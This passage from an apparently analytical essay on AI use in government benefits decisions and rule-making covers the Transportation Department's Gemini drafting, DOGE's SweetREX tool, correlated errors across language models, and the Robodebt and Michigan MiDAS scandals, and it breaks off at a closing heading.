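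In the car crash case, GPT-4o had more trouble reading the rule than getting the facts right. It made errors in 21 runs, all under the South Dakota standard. In 12 of them, it made the same mistake as the judges about when to check where the friends lived. In six, it relied on a Hawaii case that was only superficially similar, and in two it got a plain fact wrong. GPT-5 made none of these errors, and Posner and Saran found its written opinions clear and accurate throughout.

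Tax questions are closer to the work agencies do. Posner and Saran report that Nay and colleagues tested GPT models in 2024 on multiple-choice questions, and the best model got about 70% right on the US tax code and 90% on Treasury regulations. Those scores are too old to be a good measure of current models. Multiple-choice questions also supply the facts and a short list of possible answers, which makes them easier than a real tax return.

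*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that a legitimate interpretation of the law takes more than producing text, which any person or computer can do, and that supporters of AI interpretation haven't said what else it takes. Better scores wouldn't answer this objection. A benefits agency could reply that its officials can adopt the model's reading, but they can do so only if they have noticed it.

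Accuracy is harder to score when a legal standard leaves discretion, because more than one answer can be lawful. GPT-5 applied the law of the friends' home state in all 100 South Dakota runs. This is perfect accuracy if the standard allows only that answer. If it allows either state's law, GPT-5 turned an open choice into a de facto rule, and the experiment counted this as a success.

### Rewording and different claimants

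Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested how stable models' answers are by giving GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 a set of invented legal disputes and asking which side should win. According to Posner and Saran, some models were inconsistent on up to half of the questions, even when the researchers kept the wording identical and set the models' randomness to zero.

GPT-5 did much better in the car crash case. Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions to say that it was taking part in an experiment, and it still followed the law every time. But they changed the instructions rather than the story, so the disability scheme would need a different test that presents the same medical facts once in a lawyer's prose and once in broken English.

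Changes in framing did affect the older GPT-4o. When Posner and Saran told it to act as a judge in the war crimes case, the defendant's likability had no effect on its decisions. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead, likability made a significant difference. The question was essentially the same, and an agency official writing instructions for a model might easily choose either version.

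There is less evidence on whether AI treats some groups of claimants differently from others. In the car crash case, the researchers made one party more sympathetic through details like being a paramedic rather than a drug dealer, or inheriting a small house rather than a large estate. This had no significant effect on any of the eight models. In the war crimes case, results varied by model, with the defendant's likability affecting Llama 4 Scout's decisions but not Gemini 3 Pro's. The researchers changed the defendant's nationality and remorse together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Neither experiment tested for differences by race, sex or type of illness.

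A good overall score can hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose the disability model decides 95% of 100,000 claims correctly. It could be right for 96% of the 95,000 claimants with common conditions but only 76% of the 5,000 with rare ones, in which case nearly one in four people with a rare condition would get the wrong decision.

### What counts as correct?

Outside experiments, an agency has no set of known correct answers to test a model against. The easiest substitute is to compare the model with past decisions, but this can reward it for repeating old mistakes. Suppose officials got 100 out of 1,000 old disability files wrong. A model that decided every file correctly would agree with them on 900 and score 90%, while a model that copied all their mistakes would score 100%, so an agency that relied on this score would choose the less accurate model.

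Disagreement between officials also limits the score a model can reach. If two officials agree on 80% of files, a model can match their decisions at most 90% of the time on average, because it can match at most one of them on the other 20%. If a vendor advertises 95% agreement with decisions like these, its model may have learned which official handled which file.

How judges decide cases can also change quickly. Immigration judges granted 38.2% of asylum claims in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, according to a summary of TRAC's data by the law firm Cohen, Tucker & Ades. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) found that they were denying 94% by June 2026. An AI that granted asylum at the August 2024 rate would have disagreed with the June 2026 judges in at least 32 of every 100 cases.

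It isn't clear how many of those disagreements would be the AI's fault. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on an immigration law blog, attributes much of the rise in denials to two changes affecting people who arrived at the Mexican border. A model has to follow new law, so to that extent the old decisions are out of date. But TRAC also points to the Trump administration's use of its powers to fire and appoint judges. Replacing judges doesn't change what the law requires, but a model graded on recent decisions would learn from the effects of both the new law and the new judges.

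For some decisions, later events provide a better test. New York judges deciding on bail are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will fail to return to court. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues (cited in Posner and Saran and in Coglianese and Lai) found that a statistical model could cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% with no increase in crime. The researchers could check the model's predictions against what released defendants did, but they could only estimate what jailed defendants would have done. Disability decisions can rarely be checked even this well. A refused claimant who doesn't go back to work may have been too ill, or may not have found a job.

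An agency could still get a better answer key by having several experienced officials decide the same sample of files without seeing each other's answers. Where they all agree and the model gives a different answer, the model is probably wrong, though the officials could share a mistake. Where the officials disagree, the agency should find out whether they disagree about the facts, the meaning of the rule or how to use their discretion. More evidence might settle a dispute about facts, and a lawyer might settle one about meaning. If the officials still disagree after that, the agency faces a policy choice that it can't resolve by measuring accuracy.

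## How well does AI draft general rules?

An agency can test an AI on old claims because most claims have a right answer, but most rules don't. Nobody can look up whether a disability benefit should go to people who can't walk 200 meters or only to those who can't walk 150, so the agency can't score an AI's choice. The value of an AI's draft therefore depends largely on whether officials can find its flaws and how long that takes.

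*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes that an agency should not use a language model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work from scratch. A lawyer can check a model's finding that a rule complies with one court decision by reading that decision. Checking that the rule complies with every relevant decision requires the lawyer to find and read them all, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

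Checking is important because language models write well even when they are wrong. Ascher warns that their polished, authoritative writing encourages automation bias.

### Checking each part of the work

Making a rule involves finding the legal authority for it, gathering evidence, weighing costs and benefits, writing the text and answering public comments. AI can help with all of these tasks, but some of its results are much easier to check than others.

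Language models are good at explaining widely discussed legal ideas and at finding passages in a statute they are given. Suppose a draft disability rule cites a section that lets the agency decide what counts as medical evidence. A lawyer can check that citation by reading the section, which takes ten minutes. But if the draft also states that no other law limits the agency's choice, the lawyer can't confirm that from the model's citations.

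AI's use of evidence raises a similar problem. *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo by Skerry (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that in 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration used AI to search reports of bad reactions for unnoticed links to particular drugs. Scientists can investigate each link such a tool suggests. They can also catch invented references fairly easily. The White House's May 2025 *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, which an assistant could have discovered by looking them up. Checking that a real study supports the sentence citing it takes longer, and finding the important studies that the model left out takes longer still.

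Skerry argues that because of such omissions, checking an AI's evidence would probably take longer than having experts gather it themselves. This prediction is not based on measurements, and Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rule-making. Skerry's claim is plausible where the evidence is scattered, but less so where an expert already knows the main studies and would quickly notice a missing one.

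Skerry summarizes the more optimistic case made by Nay and Paredes, who think AI could compare many more variables and assumptions than people can when weighing costs and benefits. Suppose an AI estimates that changing the disability threshold from 200 to 150 meters would disqualify 5,000 people who each receive $10,000 a year, saving $50 million a year. An economist can easily check the multiplication and compare the 5,000 with past claims, but these checks won't show whether the saving justifies taking the benefit away from those people. Skerry objects that AI can't make such moral decisions the way people do. A more practical worry is that a model's choice of what to count can build in a moral judgment, which an official who checks only the arithmetic will adopt without noticing.

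The rule's text is short enough for officials to check closely, and they should try it on invented claimants as well as read it. A draft that says "cannot walk 200 meters" without "reliably" reads well, but the 4,000 claimants with bad days would now clearly fail the test. An official who tried the draft on an invented claimant with bad days would probably notice the problem.

Even a careful reader may think less about a rule than someone who has to write it. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An official has to decide what "reliably" means when drafting the walking test, but may never consider the question when reading a fluent draft.

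Agencies have used software to sort public comments for years. At a panel in July 2026, Cary Coglianese recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces. He said that language software now sorts comments quickly and "rather effectively" (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

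However, counting supporters is of limited use because notice and comment is not a vote. The agency has to answer significant objections, so one doctor's letter explaining why walking tests are misleading could matter more than 10,000 identical postcards.

### How to test a comment summary

Random checks are a poor way to find out whether an AI has missed an important comment. Suppose the disability rule draws 20,000 comments, 40 of which raise objections that the agency must answer, and the AI's summary leaves out four of the 40. An official who reads 500 comments at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of those four. Reading all 20,000 would reveal the omissions, but it would also require the work that the summary was meant to save.

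Ascher suggests two cheaper tests. The agency could run the model on comments from an old rule-making and compare the summary with the agency's own analysis from the time. Or staff could pick out comments on the new rule that they consider significant and check whether the summary covers them. If it missed two of 20, it probably missed others too.

The model could do well on the test on old comments by remembering the official analysis, since agencies publish their answers to comments and the model may have seen them during training. The agency should use a rule-making that finished after the model's training did. It should also look into any objections that only the model found, since the original staff may have missed some.

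Ascher leaves open whether comment review passes the cost-of-checking principle. A court can strike down a rule because the agency ignored a significant comment, so even a low rate of omissions could put the rule at risk. But these tests could show that a model misses fewer objections than the contractors it replaces. In that case, refusing to use the model would make the rule more likely to be struck down.

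### The Transportation Department's 20-minute draft

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to use AI for far more than sorting comments. In December 2025, it showed more than 100 employees how its version of Google's Gemini could write regulations, according to a ProPublica report the next month based on department records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said Gemini could produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds and do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Staff would do the rest, which one employee took to mean proofreading.

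To demonstrate, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini. The result looked like a notice of proposed rule-making, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. That text is the rule itself, and the rest of a notice mostly explains and justifies it.

At a meeting in January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to get from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. He said getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he also said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ. We want good enough," and added, "We're flooding the zone."

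The demonstration is weak evidence of how well AI can draft rules. A serious user would give the model the statute, the evidence and the policy decisions rather than a few keywords, and newer models would probably do better. Missing text is also easy to spot. A rule with one wrong number would be more dangerous because it would look finished.

The claim of 80% to 90% could well be true if measured by page count. The air-quality revision that Caputo describes changed one number and needed a 200-page preamble, so an AI could have written nearly all of it without helping to choose the number. The presenter reportedly dismissed most preamble text as "word salad", but courts look in the preamble for the agency's reasons, so an agency can lose a case over a careless one even if the rule is sensible.

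The 30-day target leaves almost the whole month for people to review a draft written in 20 minutes. That might be enough for a minor correction, but DOT's rules also cover aircraft and gas pipelines, where a mistake can kill people, and the department has fewer employees to catch mistakes. It had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

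One employee briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. Dooling writes in a paper abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rule-makings. Outsiders therefore can't compare rules that began as AI drafts with other rules.

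The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since put in writing, in an AI policy dated August 26, 2026, that a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate AI results used for a final action document. The policy's effective date is still a placeholder, "July XX, 2026", and offices can ask for waivers. The policy doesn't specify how long the review should take or how the employee should do it, so either a quick read or a month's work could meet the requirement.

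The policy's deletion rule could also make the review harder. The department will delete generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must move official records into a separate system. Ascher recommends that reviewers see the prompts, because models tend to give answers users want to hear. A request for "the best case for a 150-meter threshold" will produce a very different draft from a request to compare 150 with 200. On a 30-day schedule, an official reviewing the draft in the fourth week might not be able to find out which request the drafter made in the first week.

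### SweetREX and the housing rules

SweetREX is a tool that finds regulations to delete and drafts the documents needed to delete them. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led until May 2025, introduced it at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that summer.

DOGE explained how the tool worked in the training documents collected in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). The AI received each section of a regulation with the statutes it was based on, and judged whether a statute required that section. It put the answer in a spreadsheet, along with recommendations to delete all or part of the section. Staff could agree, disagree or exclude the section from the process. The software would then draft the proposed rule and, after the public commented, group the comments and draft the final rule.

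Asking whether a statute *requires* a section is a poor test of whether to delete it. Congress often tells an agency to run a program and leaves the details to the agency. The disability statute might promise support to people with "seriously limited mobility" without mentioning any distance. An AI could correctly answer that no statute requires the 200-meter threshold, but deleting it would leave officials without a common standard for deciding claims. SweetREX's reviewers could keep a section that was necessary for another reason, but they had to justify keeping it.

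DOGE told reviewers, "We start with the position that the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case." A reviewer who wanted to keep a section that the AI considered unnecessary had to write three or four sentences on why it was essential. Overruling the AI to delete a section took about one sentence, and agreeing with the AI took only a selection in the spreadsheet. A busy reviewer would therefore be more likely to miss a section deleted by mistake than one kept by mistake.

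A presumption in favor of deletion makes the reviewers' agreement weak evidence that the AI was right. The presumption isn't improper in itself, because the president had ordered agencies to cut regulations and voters can hold a president responsible for that.

The AI also had to apply nine criteria, some of which required policy judgments. One covered regulations whose costs to private parties appeared to outweigh their public benefits, "based on a high-level policy consideration". Yet a slide on the model's inputs listed only statutes and related legal documents, and according to another, a more complex economic analysis would follow in about a month. Without data on costs, the model would have had to rely on its training or on how the instructions framed the question.

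Slides dated July 1, 2025, obtained by *The Washington Post*, set a goal of using DOGE's AI tool to eliminate about half of roughly 200,000 federal regulations. Lambert posted excerpts of the newspaper's findings in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. Documents that HUD later released, covered in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, give more detail, though HUD withheld over 100 others, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

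| DOGE's claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| The tool completed decisions on 1,083 HUD regulatory sections in under two weeks | Three HUD employees and internal documents confirmed that an AI reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, perhaps over 1,000, and suggested edits or deletions |
| It wrote "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The HUD employees' confirmation doesn't cover this |
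| It cuts the review of over 100,000 comments from about 36 hours to 2.4 | A former Labor Department official said that such reviews often took weeks, even for rushed rules |
| Agency staff control every decision | Staff had the final say, but under instructions that made deletion the default |

The "decisions" were recommendations to staff, so they don't show that HUD repealed 1,083 sections. One of FedScoop's sources said it isn't clear from the documents whether HUD wrote or rescinded even one rule because of SweetREX. HUD didn't answer when FedScoop asked whether it had deployed the tool, and SweetREX isn't on HUD's public list of AI uses.

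The 36-hour baseline for reviewing comments is implausible because it would give human reviewers 1.3 seconds per comment. Staff can quickly set aside the many copies in a mass campaign, but the figure still makes sense only if people read very few of the comments. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) put the AI's time at less than half an hour, so the claimed speed varies between accounts. Neither figure measures how many significant objections the AI would miss.

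The best evidence on accuracy comes from a HUD employee who took part in the review and told the *Post* that the AI had misread the language in "a couple places" and wrongly concluded that a regulation went beyond the statute. This confirms that the tool made legal errors but doesn't establish how often. Two errors would be an excellent record if experts had closely checked all 1,083 sections, but alarming if they had only had time to check 20.

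HUD could easily have arranged a better trial. It could have asked several lawyers to judge 100 sections without seeing the AI's answers, then compared the results. It could also have given the AI's recommendations to two groups of reviewers, with deletion as the default for one group and keeping the section as the default for the other. If the groups reached very different decisions, it would mean the default had strongly influenced them.

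### Other tools for writing and searching laws

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that AI would help write new laws and propose changes to old ones, and its government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Like DOT's 20 minutes, that figure measures only speed, so it can't be used to judge whether the laws will be good.

AI can be more clearly useful for searching existing law. San Francisco's city attorney used a search tool from Stanford University to find the reports that city law requires officials to write, including outdated ones the city could stop producing. This resembles SweetREX's task, but the question is much narrower. A lawyer can confirm each result by reading one passage, and if the tool misses a requirement, the city keeps producing a report it may not need.

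Skerry recounts that ACUS suggested in 2023 that agencies use algorithms to find typographical errors, wrong cross-references and redundant rules. A wrong cross-reference is quick to confirm, but redundancy needs more care because two similar rules may differ in a way that matters to someone.

Ascher reports that the Treasury Department's tool can both identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents for rescinding them. Combining these tasks saves time, but the tool then repeats any mistake from its search in the draft, as a confidently worded legal argument. A reviewer who reads only the draft may not think to question it.

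### When checking uses up the time saved

Agencies have good reason to write rules faster. If a new disability rule would grant the 4,000 claimants with bad days a benefit of $10,000 a year each, finishing it a year sooner would get them $40 million that they would otherwise go without. Agencies have also lost many of their rule writers, and Ascher expects future administrations to face the same shortage, whatever their politics.

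The time saved is the time it takes to do a task by hand minus the time it takes to check the AI's version. If staff need 400 hours to write a preamble and 100 to check one, AI saves 300 hours. Suppose they also need 400 hours to gather the evidence for the rule. Checking the studies an AI found takes 80 hours, but looking for the ones it missed means doing most of the search by hand, which might take another 350. Checking would then take 430 hours, 30 more than gathering the evidence without AI. Under Ascher's principle, the agency should let AI draft the preamble but have people gather the evidence.

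The principle is too strict in one respect, because it compares AI with a perfect search by people. Human experts miss studies too, and nobody repeats their work to check. If tests on similar subjects show that an AI misses fewer studies than an agency's staff do, the agency could reasonably rely on the AI with lighter checks. The tests need to be recent because models change quickly, which is also why Ascher calls the whole analysis provisional.

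An agency can also use AI without having to check its output for omissions. Staff could gather the evidence first and then ask a model what they have missed. They can check each suggestion quickly, and if the model's list is incomplete, they are no worse off. This makes the rule better but saves no time, so it suits an agency that cares more about quality than speed.

For an agency that wants speed, the number of drafts matters as much as their quality. Ascher argues that an agency should use no more AI output than people can review. Suppose ten officials have 18,000 working hours a year between them. If a proper check of an AI-drafted rule takes 600 hours, they can check 30 rules a year. If the agency has AI draft 300, each rule gets 60 hours, which is a tenth of what it needs but still far more than the eleven minutes the same officials could give each disability claim.

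## How far does a single error spread?

Some mistakes will get past even careful checks, and when many decisions share a cause, a mistake in one is probably in others too. The usual view is that an agency should let AI decide cases and keep the rules for people, because a wrong case decision harms one person and a wrong rule harms everyone it covers. That is right only about isolated slips, such as a model misreading a date in one claimant's medical file.

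The usual view also exaggerates the damage from a bad rule. Suppose the legislature wanted to pay people who can't walk 200 meters, but the drafted rule sets the limit at 150. Only people who can walk 150 meters but not 200 wrongly lose the benefit, and the result is the same for everyone else. A wrong rule may therefore affect far fewer people than it covers. Since a wrong case decision may also affect far more than one person, comparing the two takes some arithmetic.

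### The same 3,000 errors, scattered or together

Suppose, using made-up figures, that an AI decides N = 100,000 disability claims a year and has a p = 3% chance of getting each one wrong. The expected number of errors is Np, or 3,000. How far the total strays from 3,000 depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between errors on any two claims. The correlation is 0 if a mistake on one claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, and 1 if all claims are right or wrong together.

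Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If errors are unrelated, the variance is Np(1 − p). The bracket increases it because each claim can share a mistake with N − 1 others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from 3,000.

When ρ is 0, the standard deviation is about 54, so the agency would nearly always see between 2,890 and 3,110 errors. When ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,700. At that correlation, learning that one claim is wrong raises the chance that another is wrong only from 3% to just under 4%. But 100,000 claims contain about five billion pairs, so these small effects together make the total number of errors vary much more.

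This correlation makes errors come in batches without changing their average number. For example, a supplier might release good and bad updates, so that the model makes 1,300 errors in half of all years and 4,700 in the other half. That gives an average of 3,000 and a ρ of 0.01. A model that makes about 2,400 errors in nine years out of ten and 8,100 in the tenth has the same average and ρ. An agency that knew only the error rate and the correlation couldn't tell which model it had bought, though the second one's bad years are much worse.

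Human officials' errors are correlated too, since a strict official tends to be strict all year. Suppose 1,000 officials decide 100 claims each, and the correlation between errors by the same official is 0.3, thirty times the model's. The standard deviation is still only about 300, because each claim's error is correlated with those of only 99 others. This assumes that the officials' habits are unrelated. If they all follow the same misprinted manual, they will all repeat its mistake, as a single model would.

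### A rule with one defect

Now suppose the AI drafts the eligibility rule and officials decide the claims. There is a 5% chance that the rule contains a defect, and the defect would produce the wrong result in 10% of claims. The expected number of errors is 500 a year, a sixth of what the case-deciding AI makes. But no actual year has 500. Either the rule is sound and causes no errors, or it causes 10,000. (The officials' own mistakes come on top, as they would under a perfect rule.)

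Consultation reduces the chance of a bad year but not the number of claims affected in one. If public comments catch half of all defects, the chance falls to 2.5% and the expected number of affected claims falls to 250 a year. A defect that survives still affects 10,000 claims a year, or 30,000 if nobody corrects it for three years.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Average errors a year | Errors in a bad year | Chance of a bad year | Errors if the cause lasts three years |
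|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides claims, unrelated errors | 3,000 | About 3,070 | 1 in 10 | No shared cause |
| AI decides claims, ρ = 0.01, occasional bad model | 3,000 | About 8,100 | 1 in 10 | About 24,000 |
| AI drafts the rule, no consultation | 500 | 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 30,000 |
| AI drafts the rule, consultation catches half of defects | 250 | 10,000 | 1 in 40 | 30,000 |

On these numbers, delegating rule-making is clearly safer on average. Its worst case is worse than that of delegating case decisions, but by less than the usual view suggests. A bad year from the correlated model is almost as bad as a bad rule, and twice as likely. The model's de facto rule also takes effect without consultation.

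The averages depend heavily on the 5% chance of a defect, for which there is no good evidence. If the chance were 30%, the rule would cause as many expected errors as the case-deciding AI, and 30% might be realistic for a draft that took 20 minutes and nobody checked properly. Consultation might also catch fewer than half of the defects if commenters use AI to read the draft. A disability charity that asks a language model to look for problems will miss any that both its model and the agency's model overlook.

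### Different models, same mistakes

An agency could try to reduce shared errors by having one model decide claims and another check them. This helps only to the extent that the two models get different claims wrong. That depends on the correlation between two models' errors on the same claim, whereas ρ in the disability scheme measured the correlation between one model's errors on two claims.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared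 more mistakes. More accurate models, which an agency would want to buy, also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement may come from flawed questions. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

The evidence closest to an agency's work comes from Colombia. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If models with the same accuracy had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right on about 98% of questions.

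On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but an agency deciding a real claim has no way to tell which one. A few of the hardest questions were unfair because they relied on a document the models hadn't seen or a ruling made after their training.

Pairwise correlations can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). An estimate based on pairwise correlations was about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But the gap has the same explanation as the difference between the two disability models, which had equal correlations and very different bad years.

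Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to show what a second model is worth. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the disability agency's second model also has a 3% error rate, and officials correctly settle every claim on which the models disagree. If the models' errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 90 of the 100,000 claims. In a group of 15 current models, Chen found average correlations of 0.38 on one set of questions and 0.46 on another. With a correlation of 0.4, both models will be wrong on about 1,250 claims. The second model would still catch more than half of the 3,000 errors, so it is probably worth having. But an agency that assumed the errors were unrelated would underestimate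 the number it misses by a factor of about fourteen.

Buying the second model from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the models' judgments another way, that share rose slightly. A checker from a different family may also be no improvement if it is less accurate.

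Asking the same model many times is worse still. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) averaged quantity estimates from groups of 30 copies of a small model. This typically reduced the error by 1% to 2%, while averaging unbiased, independent guesses would have reduced it by 57% to 85%. Averaging removes random error, but the copies shared nearly all of their error.

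*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), however, found that groups of models chosen for their diversity gave fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability on all ten tests. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. For every 100 questions, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer correct ones, and left 5.5 more unanswered. A benefits agency might welcome that trade, since it can send unanswered claims to an official.

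Shared errors can also affect the same person in several programs. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. Even with 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates. But a claimant with an unusual illness could face a similar problem if disability, housing and transport agencies all buy models that assess it incorrectly.

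### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a shared error in benefit decisions. It was supposed to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Their entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved, describes how the system compared annual income with fortnightly benefit reports. The system divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight. If this was more than they had reported for a fortnight on benefits, it asked them to prove that they hadn't under-reported. If they couldn't, the agency demanded repayment.

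Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in one half of the year and nothing in the other, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The formula assigns A$1,000 of her earnings to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so it counts A$13,000 as undeclared earnings in the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits don't have one. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, says the government already held data showing that recipients' incomes were unstable. The scheme was also unlawful. It used average income where the law required actual income, and it left people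 to disprove debts for which the government had no adequate evidence.

Officials had reason to know this from the start. The department responsible for social security policy had advised that the proposed use of averaging was unlawful. But in March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a submission that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had investigated in 2017 after heavy public criticism and concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, more than four years after the pilot began.

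According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice* gives an earlier, lower count of about 381,000 people pursued for almost A$752 million. Not all of the 526,000 were in the student's position. When the Royal Commission's report came out, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "in many cases" people had no debt to pay (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*), so others may have owed something that the formula couldn't establish.

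The government settled a class action in 2020, for A$1.2 billion according to The New Daily (2023), and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). A further settlement of A$548.5 million in 2025 brought the total to A$2.4 billion, by Carney's count.

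### Michigan's fraud machine

Michigan made a similar mistake at about the same time. In 2013, its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect benefit fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes how it worked. When employers' wage records didn't match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. If they didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by mail, MiDAS classified them as having committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers could also lead to a fraud finding, even if the person said they hadn't meant to mislead anyone.

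The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and it could seize tax refunds and wages to collect. One woman stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account the next year, when she no longer followed its messages closely, and she didn't respond. In 2015 it charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

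In some MiDAS cases, the agency also averaged a person's earnings over a period. A consulting company had recommended doing this if the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases, of which reviewers reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later prohibited the practice.

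The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from a partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the state's final figures. The cases from October 2013 to August 2015 involved 49,910 people. Reviewers re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

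| How the agency had decided | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

These findings of fraud were wrong, but in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to, without intending to cheat. MiDAS had no way to judge intent, so it treated honest mistakes and unread emails as fraud.

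The lower reversal rate for cases with staff involvement may mean that people caught some of the mistakes, or that those cases were stronger. Either way, 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud findings. The court explains that staff applied the same "logic trees" as the computer, so having a person make the decision did little to stop the same errors from recurring across cases. The consultants had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

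Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes records that point to a major fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without having all the information it needed. Like the formulas, this fault was a shared cause of errors across many cases, and it would have harmed people even if the logic had been sound.

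The state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that only 8,205 people were eligible for it and 3,206 of them filed claims.

### What the two scandals prove about today's AI

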